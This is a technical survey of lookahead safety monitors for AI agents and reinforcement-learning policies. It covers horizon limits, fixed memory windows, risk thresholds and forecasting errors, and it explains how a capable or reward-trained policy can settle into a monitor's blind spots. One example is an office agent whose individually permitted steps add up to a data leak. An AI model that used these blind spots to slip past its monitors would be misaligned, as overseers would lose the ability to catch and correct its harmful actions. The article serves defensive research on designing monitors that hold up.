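# Lookahead monitors and capable policies: where the monitors are blind and which designs resist

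## What a lookahead monitor checks, and where it can be blind

A lookahead monitor is a program that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Each time the agent proposes an action, the monitor estimates what will follow over a limited number of steps, then allows or blocks the action. Control engineers have long used such checks on robots and vehicles. Researchers now build them for agents that use large language models to open files, run commands and send messages.

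An office agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary of it and emails the summary to someone outside the company. Each step is part of the agent's job, so a checker that looks at each step alone has no reason to stop any of them, yet together they amount to a data leak. The example comes from *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which calls this pattern safety drift, in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. In the paper's longer version, nobody means any harm. A user asks for a summary of customer feedback, and the agent sends out raw customer records along with it.

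### The setting

These terms come from control theory and reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn a reward. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car, or the files an agent has opened and the messages it has sent. An *action* moves the system from one state to the next. The *policy* is the rule, often a trained model, that the agent uses to choose its next action. The designer declares some states *unsafe*, such as the car touching a pedestrian or confidential text being in an outsider's inbox.

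For a language-model agent, an action is usually a tool call, a request to another program. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor's cycle in its simplest form. The agent issues a tool call. The monitor holds it, computes the state the call would produce, and tests that state against written rules. If the state breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something else. Otherwise the call runs and the projected state becomes the current one. The *horizon*, H, is the number of future steps a monitor considers, and in this cycle H is 1.

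Doing nothing after a monitor blocks an action can be dangerous. For example, a driving agent that refuses to steer as it nears an obstacle will hit it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore borrows the safety filter from control theory. A safety filter consists of a monitor that scores the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a rule for switching between the agent and the fallback. A trusted fallback policy is called a *backup controller*. A *shield* is a monitor that replaces or forbids actions so that a stated safety property holds, whatever the policy proposes.

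To keep a system out of unsafe states, a monitor has to raise an alarm before they become unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car will hit them whatever the driver does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a car like this one to define an *irrecoverable state*, which is a state that is not yet unsafe but from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. A monitor with a one-second horizon raises no alarm here because it checks only about the next 20 metres of road, which are clear.

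The engineer can usually list the unsafe states but not the irrecoverable ones, since that would require full knowledge of how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues get around this by assuming that every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within some fixed number of steps, H\*, no matter what the agent does. For the car, the stopping time determines H\*. A planner with perfect foresight and a horizon of at least H\* steps can then avoid irrecoverable states too. The monitor's protection therefore depends heavily on whether H\* exists and whether the monitor's horizon reaches it.

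Designers limit how far ahead a monitor looks for at least two reasons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) gives the first: where chance plays a part, the probability of a violation at some point in an endless run is often one, so a limit on that probability would rule out every action. The second is the amount of computation. With n actions available at each step, a monitor that searches every future H steps ahead has up to n^H futures to check.

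### Three questions a monitor can answer

Monitors that look alike from outside can check quite different things, depending on which policy they assume will pick later actions. Let $p_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within H steps if the agent takes action a in state s and policy π picks every later action.

*What will this agent probably do next?* Here π is the agent's own policy, so the monitor has to forecast what that policy will do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds its forecast from many recorded runs. It reduces each moment to a list of yes-or-no facts (is the stove on, is the agent in the kitchen) and counts how often one combination follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities in which the next state depends only on the present one. While the agent works, the monitor uses the table to compute the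 chance that the run stays safe, and steps in when that chance drops below a threshold. The SafetyDrift monitor also uses a table of this kind. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses simulation instead. It trains a world model, a learned predictor of what an action will do to the environment, and runs the agent's policy inside it many times. If too few of the simulated futures stay safe, a backup policy chooses the action.

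*Could anything go wrong from here?* Here the monitor assumes the worst possible policy by taking the maximum of $p_\pi(s,a)$ over all policies π. This doesn't require a forecast of what the agent will do, so nothing about the agent can make the result wrong. However, almost every useful state fails the test. For example, an office agent that has opened a confidential file and can send email is able to leak the file, so the monitor must forbid either opening the file or sending email.

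*Can some policy still keep the system safe from here?* This time π is the best policy possible, and the monitor takes the minimum. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built a monitor for video games that forbids any action with no safe continuation up to a horizon of H steps. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also handle chance. Their shield computes, for each action, the highest probability of avoiding a violation over the next k steps, and blocks actions whose probability is too far below that of the best one. Because the standard is relative, the shield always allows at least one action, even when all of them are bad. Pandya and colleagues remove the horizon from the definition and look for the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. One of their examples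 is a shopping agent that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. An account can be well above that level today and still be outside this set of states, for example because a large payment is due that can't be cancelled.

The three risks come in a fixed order, whatever the agent:

$$\min_{\pi'} p_{\pi'}(s,a)\;\le\; p_{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\max_{\pi'} p_{\pi'}(s,a)$$

At the same alarm level, a monitor built on the worst case blocks the most and one built on the best case blocks the least. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) puts part of this in terms of sets, by noting that the states from which one particular policy stays safe always lie inside the larger set of states from which at least one policy does. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) works with the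 smaller set and notes that a state can satisfy every constraint now and still lie outside it. A backup controller is useful in the gap between the two sets, where the agent will fail if left alone but a different policy could still keep it safe.

When the office agent asks to read the confidential file, the monitors can disagree. A worst-case monitor blocks the request because reading the file makes a leak possible, while a best-case monitor allows it because the agent can still refrain from sending anything. A monitor that forecasts the agent's behavior may do either, depending on what agents with access to such files have usually done next. When the agent asks to send the email, the best-case monitor should block it, since the email can't be unsent. But it can do this only if it still has a record of where the text came from.

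The control literature calls these ideas backward reachable sets, but its terms vary between papers. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016), the maximal set contains the states from which some control can drive the system into a target, and the minimal set contains those from which every control does. If the target is the set of unsafe states, the worst-case question is whether the system is inside the maximal set, and the best-case question is whether it is still outside the minimal set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses "backward reachable set" for the states that reach the target under one specific neural-network controller, whereas earlier work had meant any admissible control.

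Later sections show that the choice among these questions largely determines how well a monitor resists a capable policy. A forecast of the agent's behavior is reliable only while the agent keeps behaving as forecast. A best-case answer instead requires that a safe continuation exists and that a backup controller can find it and carry it out.

### Blind spots

A *blind spot* is a class of harmful courses of action that the monitor allows at every step. An agent can exploit a blind spot repeatedly without the monitor catching it, whereas a monitor that misses one leak in twenty at random will probably catch an agent that keeps leaking. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal counterpart for language-model agents, the compositional authorization failure. In its simplest form, every action in a single run passes its local check, but the run as a whole violates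 what the user authorised.

Blind spots have four sources. The harm may lie beyond the monitor's *horizon*. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) points out that a shield with bounded lookahead fails when more steps separate a violation from its cause than the shield looks ahead. The evidence may lie outside the monitor's *memory*. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes violations that show up only when the monitor relates the proposed action to earlier events. Each step may stay below the alarm *threshold* while the total does not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe two messages with risks of 0.45 and 0.25, which both fall below a cut-off of 0.50, although the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 0.59 if the two are independent. Finally, the *forecast* may be wrong or go unused. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM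 Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that relying more on prediction did not steadily improve the safety of language-model agents. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested models on 1,000 pairs of ethical and unethical runs and found that even strong ones have trouble telling from the first part of a run whether it will end in an unethical act.

These sources of blindness overlap. A monitor can miss the office agent's leak because its horizon is too short to foresee the email when the agent opens the file, two steps earlier, and because its memory is too short to recall the file when the agent sends the email. Either a longer horizon or a longer memory could expose the leak, so a designer who can extend only one has to choose between them.

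### How a policy ends up in a blind spot

Some policies reach a monitor's blind spots by accident. Wang and colleagues describe a household agent that puts water on to boil, gets a second request to fetch a parcel from the porch, and leaves the stove unattended. It treats the two requests as separate tasks, and the danger grows the longer it is away. Such an agent has no tendency to seek out blind spots, so how often it reaches them depends on chance and the structure of its tasks.

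Training can push a policy into a blind spot without anyone intending it. If an agent learns while a monitor blocks some of its actions, its reward comes only from the actions that get through, so a harmful course of action that gets through and earns high reward will become more frequent. Könighofer and colleagues found related evidence when they trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake with and without a shield. The shielded agents did better during learning, but in most of the experiments their final policies behaved less safely than those of agents trained without a shield. An agent that never experiences the consequence of an unsafe action has little reason to rate it badly, and penalties for blocked actions did not fix the problem. The experiments show that a policy can train behind a monitor without learning the rule the monitor enforces, which leaves nothing in the policy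 to prevent unsafe actions where the monitor is blind. They did not test whether agents discover gaps in a shield.

Other policies aim for the blind spot. An attacker may steer them there, for example by planting instructions in a document that the agent will read. Solko-Breslin and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary agent error, which also occurs in trusted surroundings. Their attacker knows the monitor's rules, the tools and how often the tools fail, but cannot switch the monitor off or rewrite its rules. They still have to assume that the attacker cannot *make* the tools fail. Pandey and colleagues consider an adversary who wants a run that passes every local check but violates the user's wishes. They point out that the agent itself may look entirely benign during such a run. A capable model could also aim for the blind spot without an attacker, if it has learned that a monitor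 is there and plans around it.

A monitor's catch rate in testing can overstate how well it will do against a policy that has found its blind spot. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of every 100 harmful runs in testing, and the one it misses always takes the same route. This monitor works well against an agent that makes mistakes at random. But a policy that has learned that route from reward, or found it by planning, takes it every time, and the catch rate falls to zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

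Whether a lookahead monitor remains effective against a capable policy depends on what it predicts, what it keeps in memory, how it adds up risk, and which of the three questions it is designed to answer. The discussion below covers the four sources of blindness, then what changes when the policy is capable and has information about the monitor. It ends with monitors that allow an action only while a safe way back remains, and the assumptions behind their guarantees.

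## Harm that arrives later than the monitor looks

A monitor that checks the next H steps can allow an action that makes harm unavoidable if the harm takes more than H steps to arrive. The monitor usually raises an alarm eventually, but by then no action can prevent the harm.

### The braking car

The earlier car, which travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second each second, needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Under full braking it covers 20t − 2.5t² metres in t seconds, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car hits it after 2 seconds, still moving at 10 metres per second. A monitor with a one-second horizon raises no alarm, because in that time the car covers only 17.5 metres if it brakes and 20 if it coasts. But the collision became unavoidable once the car came within 40 metres of the obstacle at this speed.

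The size of this gap has a simple formula. Let v be the speed, b the braking and T the horizon in seconds, with T no longer than the stopping time. A monitor that looks for any safe continuation raises the alarm only once the obstacle is within vT − bT²/2 metres, whereas the car needs v²/2b metres to stop. The difference is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}-\left(vT-\frac{bT^2}{2}\right)=\frac{(v-bT)^2}{2b}$$

On this stretch of road the car is bound to crash, but the monitor raises no alarm. At 20 metres per second, the stretch is 22.5 metres long with a one-second horizon, 10 metres with two seconds and 2.5 metres with three. It disappears at four seconds, when the horizon T equals v/b, the speed divided by the braking deceleration. The monitor never needs a longer horizon, because a car that can brake for that long without hitting anything has stopped.

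A monitor that assumes the car will hold its speed can use a shorter lookahead. It raises the alarm when the obstacle is vT metres away, so two seconds is enough here. But a monitor that has learned that this driver usually brakes for obstacles will forecast braking, so it needs the full four seconds.

The agent controls v, so it also controls how long the horizon has to be. At 40 metres per second the car needs 8 seconds and 160 metres to stop, so the four-second monitor that had no gap at 20 metres per second now has one of 40 metres. This can happen even if the policy doesn't know about the monitor. If its reward rises with speed, training will make it drive faster, which lengthens the necessary horizon. A speed cap of 20 metres per second prevents this, because four seconds is then always enough as long as the brakes work normally. On ice, where the same brakes might slow the car by only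 1 metre per second each second, stopping from 20 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 200 metres.

### The general condition

The stopping time is a special case of H\*, the upper limit that Thomas and colleagues assume on the delay between an irrecoverable state and the harm. Looking ahead H\* steps is enough for a monitor that predicts perfectly and tries every sequence of H\* actions from the state a proposed action would produce. If that state is irrecoverable, every sequence reaches an unsafe state, so the monitor blocks the action. If even one sequence stays safe for H\* steps, the state is recoverable, which means there is some way to stay safe forever. From a recoverable state, the monitor always has an action it can allow, because at least one action leads to another recoverable state.

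The argument fails if the search is shorter. If H\* is the smallest number of steps that works, the agent can delay the harm for H\* − 1 steps from some irrecoverable state. A monitor that searches only that far finds a safe-looking sequence and lets the agent enter that state.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, call the same condition finite irrecoverability. They expect it to hold when the controls have enough influence over the motion and the designer has chosen the unsafe states sensibly. The condition fails when an inevitable harm can take arbitrarily long to arrive, as with a car that has no top speed.

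In a deterministic system with finitely many states, H\* always exists. A run that passes only through irrecoverable states can't visit the same state twice, since the agent could then avoid harm by repeating the loop forever. So H\* is smaller than the number of states. But that number can be enormous. The Atari console, a common test bed for reinforcement learning, has 128 bytes of memory, which allows 2^1024 configurations.

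Atari games also show how much the delay varies from one kind of harm to another. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety rules for them and called a rule shallow if an agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most 10 frames earlier. In Assault, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the player can prevent this by holding fire one frame before it happens. In Bowling, the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins.

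The shield looked five steps ahead and, without retraining, made both tested agents obey all the shallow rules. But 26 of the 43 rules failed in every run for one agent, and 21 for the other, with or without the shield. The shield takes a safe five-step path whenever one exists, so each of these failures traces back to a moment when no such path was left. When that happens, the shield returns control to the agent's original policy.

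### No fixed horizon suits every system

Engineers often pair an untrusted controller with a trusted one and switch between them, which they call runtime assurance. A natural rule is to simulate the untrusted controller for a while and switch to the trusted one if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-state system in which this rule fails.

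The system starts in state q₀, and the trusted controller can keep it there forever. The untrusted controller moves it to q₁, and from there either controller takes it to the unsafe state in one step. A monitor that checks only one step ahead lets the untrusted controller act in q₀ because q₁ isn't unsafe, but switching to the trusted controller at q₁ can no longer prevent the violation.

Checking two steps ahead would be enough for this system. But adding one more state between q₁ and the unsafe state would make a two-step monitor fail, and adding a hundred would make a hundred-step monitor fail. Miller and colleagues point out that a longer path delays the harm but doesn't make it avoidable.

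This is consistent with the argument for H\*, because every finite system has some horizon that is long enough for it, but no single horizon is long enough for all of them. A designer who fixes H before knowing what the agent will be connected to therefore has no guarantee that H is long enough. The same is true if the agent can change the system's H\* as it acts, as the car does by speeding up.

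Real systems also have states like q₁. A vehicle has inertia and its controls respond with a delay, so a backup controller can take over too late to prevent a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that checks two squares ahead. It avoids a vat of acid next to its path but steps onto a conveyor belt that will carry it into another vat further on. Miller and colleagues also tested lookahead monitors on simulated vehicles following a leader, from cars on a straight road to aircraft flying among buildings, and report that scenarios in which these monitors allow a violation are common. An established repair is to have the monitor check whether the backup controller could keep the system safe starting from the next state, instead of whether that state is safe. A single step of lookahead is then enough. Miller and colleagues show that this repair is safe but can block harmless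 uses of the untrusted controller. Their method instead trains the switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state.

### Pricing distant harm

A designer can also train the policy to avoid irrecoverable states by penalizing the harm that follows, instead of extending the monitor's horizon. Thomas and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be. In their setting, every step earns a reward between r_min and r_max, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Once the system enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives a penalty C at every step from then on.

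Compare the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. An action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state can earn at most r_max for H\* steps, after which the agent pays C forever. A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, and so to earn at least r_min at every step. Because of the discount, the steps after the first H\* carry a share $w=\gamma^{H^*}$ of the total weight, and the first H\* steps carry the rest. The safe action is therefore sure to be worth more if

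$$(1-w)\,r_{\max}-w\,C<r_{\min}$$

and solving this for C gives the bound:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before harm arrives, because the delay is an exponent on the discount factor γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough if harm arrives within 10 steps. The penalty has to be 1.74 for harm within 100 steps, about 151 within 500 steps, and about 23,000 within 1,000 steps. A penalty of 10 per step is sure to work only if the harm arrives within 238 steps. With a longer delay, a policy that maximises its reward perfectly may prefer the harmful course, because the discounted penalty can be smaller than the reward it earns on the way. Discounting therefore limits lookahead gradually rather than at a fixed step.

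The same fading affects monitors that use a learned estimate of long-run safety instead of a search. Tan and colleagues train a value function, which estimates future reward, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for every step without a violation and ends at the first violation. A state from which the agent can stay safe forever is worth 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. A state that leads to harm in at most k steps is worth (1−γ^k)/(1−γ) under the best possible play. That is about 10 for k = 10, which is easy to tell from 100, but 99.3 for k = 500.

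To use such a function as a monitor, the designer sets a cut-off between the two kinds of state. Tan and colleagues prove that this works if the error in the learned values is less than γ^H/(2(1−γ)) in every state, where H is the longest delay. The values can be wrong by up to 45 points out of 100 at H = 10, but by only a third of a point at H = 500. In their experiments on balancing a pole on a moving cart, the plainest network met the conditions for a valid safety certificate in about 48% of the sampled states. Limiting its output to the possible range raised that to 75%.

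### Why designers keep horizons short

A longer horizon would let the monitor catch later harm, but it requires much more computation. An Atari joystick allows 18 different actions, so a full search covers up to 1.9 million futures over five steps and 3.6 trillion over ten. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield avoids most of this work by trying the agent's own plan first and searching for others only if that plan fails. The computation still grows exponentially with the horizon, and a rule like the one for Bowling would need a horizon of hundreds of frames.

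In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) timed their shield on a laptop-class processor while it guarded one of the players in two-player Snake. Every computation took less than a second when the shield looked up to 17 steps ahead. The slowest took about three seconds at 20 steps and minutes near 30. With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent lost no games to collisions during training and later won about 96% of its games, against 54% for an agent trained without a shield. A short horizon can therefore work very well where mistakes have quick consequences. In a longer version of the paper, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between one decision and the next, and warn that with too short a horizon an agent can reach a state where every available action is risky.

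Simulation avoids the exponential search over action sequences because it follows only what the agent is likely to do. Goodall and Belardinelli contrast the five-step search of the Atari shield with an earlier method that runs the agent's policy inside a learned world model and looks 15 steps ahead. Under their theorem, such a monitor needs about 2,950 simulated futures to estimate the chance of staying safe to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether each future runs for 15 steps or 150.

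A longer forecast does require a more accurate world model. To keep the estimate within ε over n steps, the theorem requires the model's error at each step to be at most ε/n, where the error is the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event. For ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.0033 per step for a 15-step forecast and 0.00033 for a 150-step one. The theorem requires this accuracy in every state, though according to the paper, accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough.

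Errors build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. After a few steps the model may be predicting from states unlike any in its training data, where it is even less accurate. Thomas and colleagues have the same problem because their method also runs a learned model forward. They want a horizon longer than H\*, but they don't know H\*, and errors can grow with every extra step. They tried 5 and 10 steps on simulated walking and running robots, found 10 slightly better, and used it throughout.

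Goodall and Belardinelli extend the monitor's lookahead by adding a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the risk remaining after the simulation stops. This avoids running the world model any further, but the monitor depends on the critic for everything beyond that point. If the critic discounts the future, it will also have trouble telling a safe state from one where harm is far off, as Tan and colleagues' values illustrate.

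Even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power, a longer horizon is a problem when the system is noisy, because risk accumulates with each step. Suppose every step carries at least a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, whatever the agent does. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is then at most 37%, and for 5,000 steps it is below 1%. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, describe two possibilities for an endless run. If there is a safe region that the system never leaves once inside, such as a parking space for the car, the chance of staying safe forever is the chance of reaching that region safely. If there is no such region, the chance is zero. This is the case for any system with added noise of unlimited size, such as the bell-curve noise that engineers often assume.

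Safety certificates, which prove a minimum chance of staying safe, have the same problem, but it develops gradually. One standard kind uses a function that is at least 1 on every unsafe state. If the function starts no higher than η and its expected value rises by at most β per step, the chance of staying safe for H steps is at least 1 − (η + βH). With η = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this guarantee falls to zero after 95 steps.

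Designers therefore limit the risk over the next H steps and repeat the check at every step. The check is then useful, but it no longer limits the risk of the whole run, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

### What happens when the horizon changes

In August 2026, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues measured the effect of the horizon directly in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield starts with the possible transitions between states and learns their probabilities from the agent's experience during training. It normally allows an action if some way of continuing keeps the risk of a violation within the next h steps at or below 5%, assuming the worst case for any probability that is still uncertain. The researchers trained agents with ten horizons, from 6 to 200 steps,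 in five small simulated environments, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

The horizon made a large difference in two of the five environments. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows that road for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but risks slipping into an unsafe state. In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in, and the later checkpoints are riskier.

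| Horizon (steps) | Crossroads, unsafe runs | Crossroads, reward | Gravity, unsafe runs | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 9.57 | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 150 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 2.5% | 3.81 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

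With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent at the crossroads took the road with the higher reward, and its final policy was exactly as dangerous as an unshielded agent's. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the length of the roads, the danger disappeared. A designer who raised the horizon from 6 to 75 steps and stopped there would have seen no benefit. This is also a measured case of reward drawing a policy into a blind spot, since the agent had no information about the shield's horizon and learned only which road gave more reward.

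In the gravity environment, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward. Going from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also eliminated almost all of the reward. Much of that loss seems to come from the shield's uncertainty about the probabilities rather than from the longer horizon itself. When a shield with a horizon of 100 was given the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 with 4.5% of runs unsafe. With the learning shield at the same horizon, the agent earned only 8.27, with 4.0% of runs unsafe.

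The horizon hardly affected safety in the other three environments. In one of them, an aircraft must avoid another plane and runs end after 20 steps, so a longer horizon gives the monitor nothing more to check. The share of unsafe runs there stayed between 8.2% and 8.3% at every horizon.

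## Harmful sequences longer than the monitor's memory

A monitor can also miss harm because it doesn't look far enough back, and a longer lookahead horizon can't make up for evidence the monitor has already discarded. Computer security researchers measured this blindness more than twenty years ago, in a detector simple enough for them to work out exactly what it misses.

### A detector with a fixed window

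A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or connect to a network. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) tried to recognise break-ins from the order of these calls alone, ignoring details such as which file a program opened. They recorded a program in normal use, slid a fixed-length window along the record one call at a time, and listed every distinct sequence. They then slid the same window over new activity and counted a mismatch whenever the sequence in it wasn't on the list.

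Their small example uses a window of three calls and the normal record "open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap", where mmap maps a file into memory. The record has five windows, but the first and last are identical, so the list of normal sequences has four entries. If the sixth call changes from read to mmap, the windows "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap" are new. The detector flags both, although the program has made each of these calls before.

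The method's name, stide, is short for "sequence time-delay embedding", as Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter explain in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999). Stide records only whether a sequence has occurred, so one that appeared once in a million calls counts as fully normal.

Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded over 1.5 million calls from the mail program sendmail and found only 1,318 distinct sequences of ten calls. The test found mismatches in all the intrusions they tried, including failed attempts. But for one intrusion, called decode, it found none when the window was shorter than six calls. They concluded that six or slightly more was the best length, and chose ten to leave a margin for error. Other researchers used six, though there was no established reason why shorter windows failed.

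### Why six?

Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the number to what they call a *minimal foreign sequence*. Such a sequence never occurs in the normal records, although every shorter sequence inside it does.

Suppose an office agent's normal records contain two routines equally often. In one, the agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and saves it to an internal folder. In the other, it reads a public web page, writes a summary and emails it to a client. The sequence "read confidential file, write summary, email client" never appears in these records, but both pairs of neighbouring steps in it are common. A monitor with a two-step window therefore flags nothing, while one with a three-step window catches the leak.

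Tan and Maxion suspected that the decode intrusion contained a minimal foreign sequence of six calls and no shorter one. They first tested the general relationship on artificial data, which they could fully control. Their training stream had a million elements drawn from the numbers 1 to 8. About 98% of it repeated those numbers in order, and the rest supplied some rare sequences. The test streams were also a million elements long and repeated the same pattern, except for one minimal foreign sequence inserted into each. They used foreign sequences of every length from 2 to 9 and windows of every length from 2 to 15, which made 112 test streams.

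As Stide's window moves onto an inserted anomaly, it covers part of the anomaly and some of the surrounding data, and this mixture could happen to be foreign. Stide would then raise an alarm because of the mixture rather than the anomaly itself. Tan and Maxion therefore replaced any anomaly that created a foreign sequence at its edges.

Stide detected the anomaly whenever its window was at least as long as the anomaly, and gave no response when the window was shorter. It missed the anomaly in 28 of the 112 tests. For a nine-element anomaly, a window of eight did no better than a window of two.

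The original detector also had a second stage, which counted the mismatches among recent windows, for example the last 20. Tan and Maxion left it out because it couldn't have changed the result. If no window produces a mismatch, the count is zero however many windows it covers. Adding up weak signals can reveal a slow build-up of suspicious behavior, but only if some of the windows produce a signal.

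The researchers then examined 11 recordings of intrusions and error conditions from the original sendmail data. Ten contained a minimal foreign sequence of two calls. The other, from the decode intrusion, had a single minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The number six therefore came from one recording. Without that recording, a window of two would have been enough for this set, and another group had already found that two was enough for its own data.

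Lee and Xiang had suggested a different explanation for the number. In the same data, the uncertainty about the next call almost disappears once the preceding six or seven calls are known. Tan and Maxion found a similar drop at length six in completely random data, which has no normal behavior to learn. They also showed that stide detected an inserted foreign symbol equally well in regular and irregular data, so this uncertainty doesn't explain what stide misses.

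They cautioned, however, that nobody had shown the attack caused the six-call sequence, which might have been normal activity missing from the training records. Designers also can't use their result to choose a window from normal records alone, because foreign sequences appear only in new data.

A second detector, the *Markov detector*, had no blind region in the same tests. It estimates how likely each element is, given the ones just before it. Tan and Maxion had built every anomaly from rare parts, each making up at most 0.5% of the training data, so even a short window contained something improbable. The advantage may not carry over to anomalies built from common parts. In the office agent's records, half of all summaries lead to an email, so a Markov detector with a two-step window gives the email a probability of 0.5, which is too high to flag.

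### Why a longer window is a poor repair

Tan and Maxion thought an overlong window wasted computing power but didn't reduce accuracy. Li and Das (2004), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, showed that this is true only if the training records contain all normal behavior. If they don't, harmless activity also produces foreign sequences, and a monitor with a longer window flags more of them.

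Let $m_A$ be the length of the shortest minimal foreign sequence in an attack, and $m_N$ the length of the shortest one in new but harmless activity. By Li and Das's theorem, a window of length w catches the attack and raises no false alarm on the harmless activity exactly when

$$m_A \le w < m_N$$

If harmless activity contains a new sequence of four calls and the shortest new sequence in the attack is six calls long, no window length satisfies both conditions. More training data can help by raising $m_N$, but complete records become harder to collect as the window grows. The sendmail data has 53 different calls, so there are about 10^17 possible sequences of ten calls, and each extra call multiplies that number by 53.

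Sendmail uses only a tiny fraction of these sequences. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose system programs partly because, unlike human users, they do a narrow range of things and change little over time. An agent that takes requests in ordinary language is probably closer to a human user in its range and variability, so its normal records will have more gaps. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry attacks on host-based intrusion detection systems*, showed that designers must also judge such detectors against an adversary who knows how they work.

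### Remembering facts instead of steps

Suppose an agent reads a credentials file at step 3 and asks to send a message outside the company at step 40, a combination the designer wants to forbid. One monitor keeps the last ten steps, and another keeps a single flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reads credentials.

| Step | Agent's action | Steps in the window | Window includes the credentials? | Flag |
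|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lists the files in a folder | 1–2 | No | 0 |
| 3 | Reads the credentials | 1–3 | Yes | 1 |
| 12 | Edits a report | 3–12 | Yes | 1 |
| 13 | Runs a calculation | 4–13 | No | 1 |
| 40 | Asks to send an external message | 31–40 | No | 1 |

The credentials drop out of the first monitor's window at step 13, so nothing in the window justifies blocking the message at step 40. The second monitor blocks the message because the flag is still 1, and it would also block it at step 4,000.

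A window of 38 steps would cover both events, but a detector like stide compares the whole sequence, including the 36 steps in between. If the agent has 20 tools, there are about 7 × 10^46 possible sequences for those steps. Nearly all of them will be missing from the normal records, so the detector will report almost any long run as anomalous, whether or not it involves credentials. The flag works because steps that don't matter to the rule don't affect it.

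The flag also makes lookahead more useful. If the designer includes the flag in the state, "credentials read and external message sent" becomes an unsafe state. At step 40 the agent is one step away from that state, so a monitor with a horizon of 1 can stop it. The SafetyDrift monitor carries a cumulative safety state through the run for a similar purpose.

With a single flag, the monitor blocks all external messages for the rest of the run once the agent has read the credentials, even a message that only confirms a lunch booking. A finer method labels the data and keeps the labels when the agent copies or combines it. The monitor then blocks a message only if labelled data flows into it, which still causes some false alarms.

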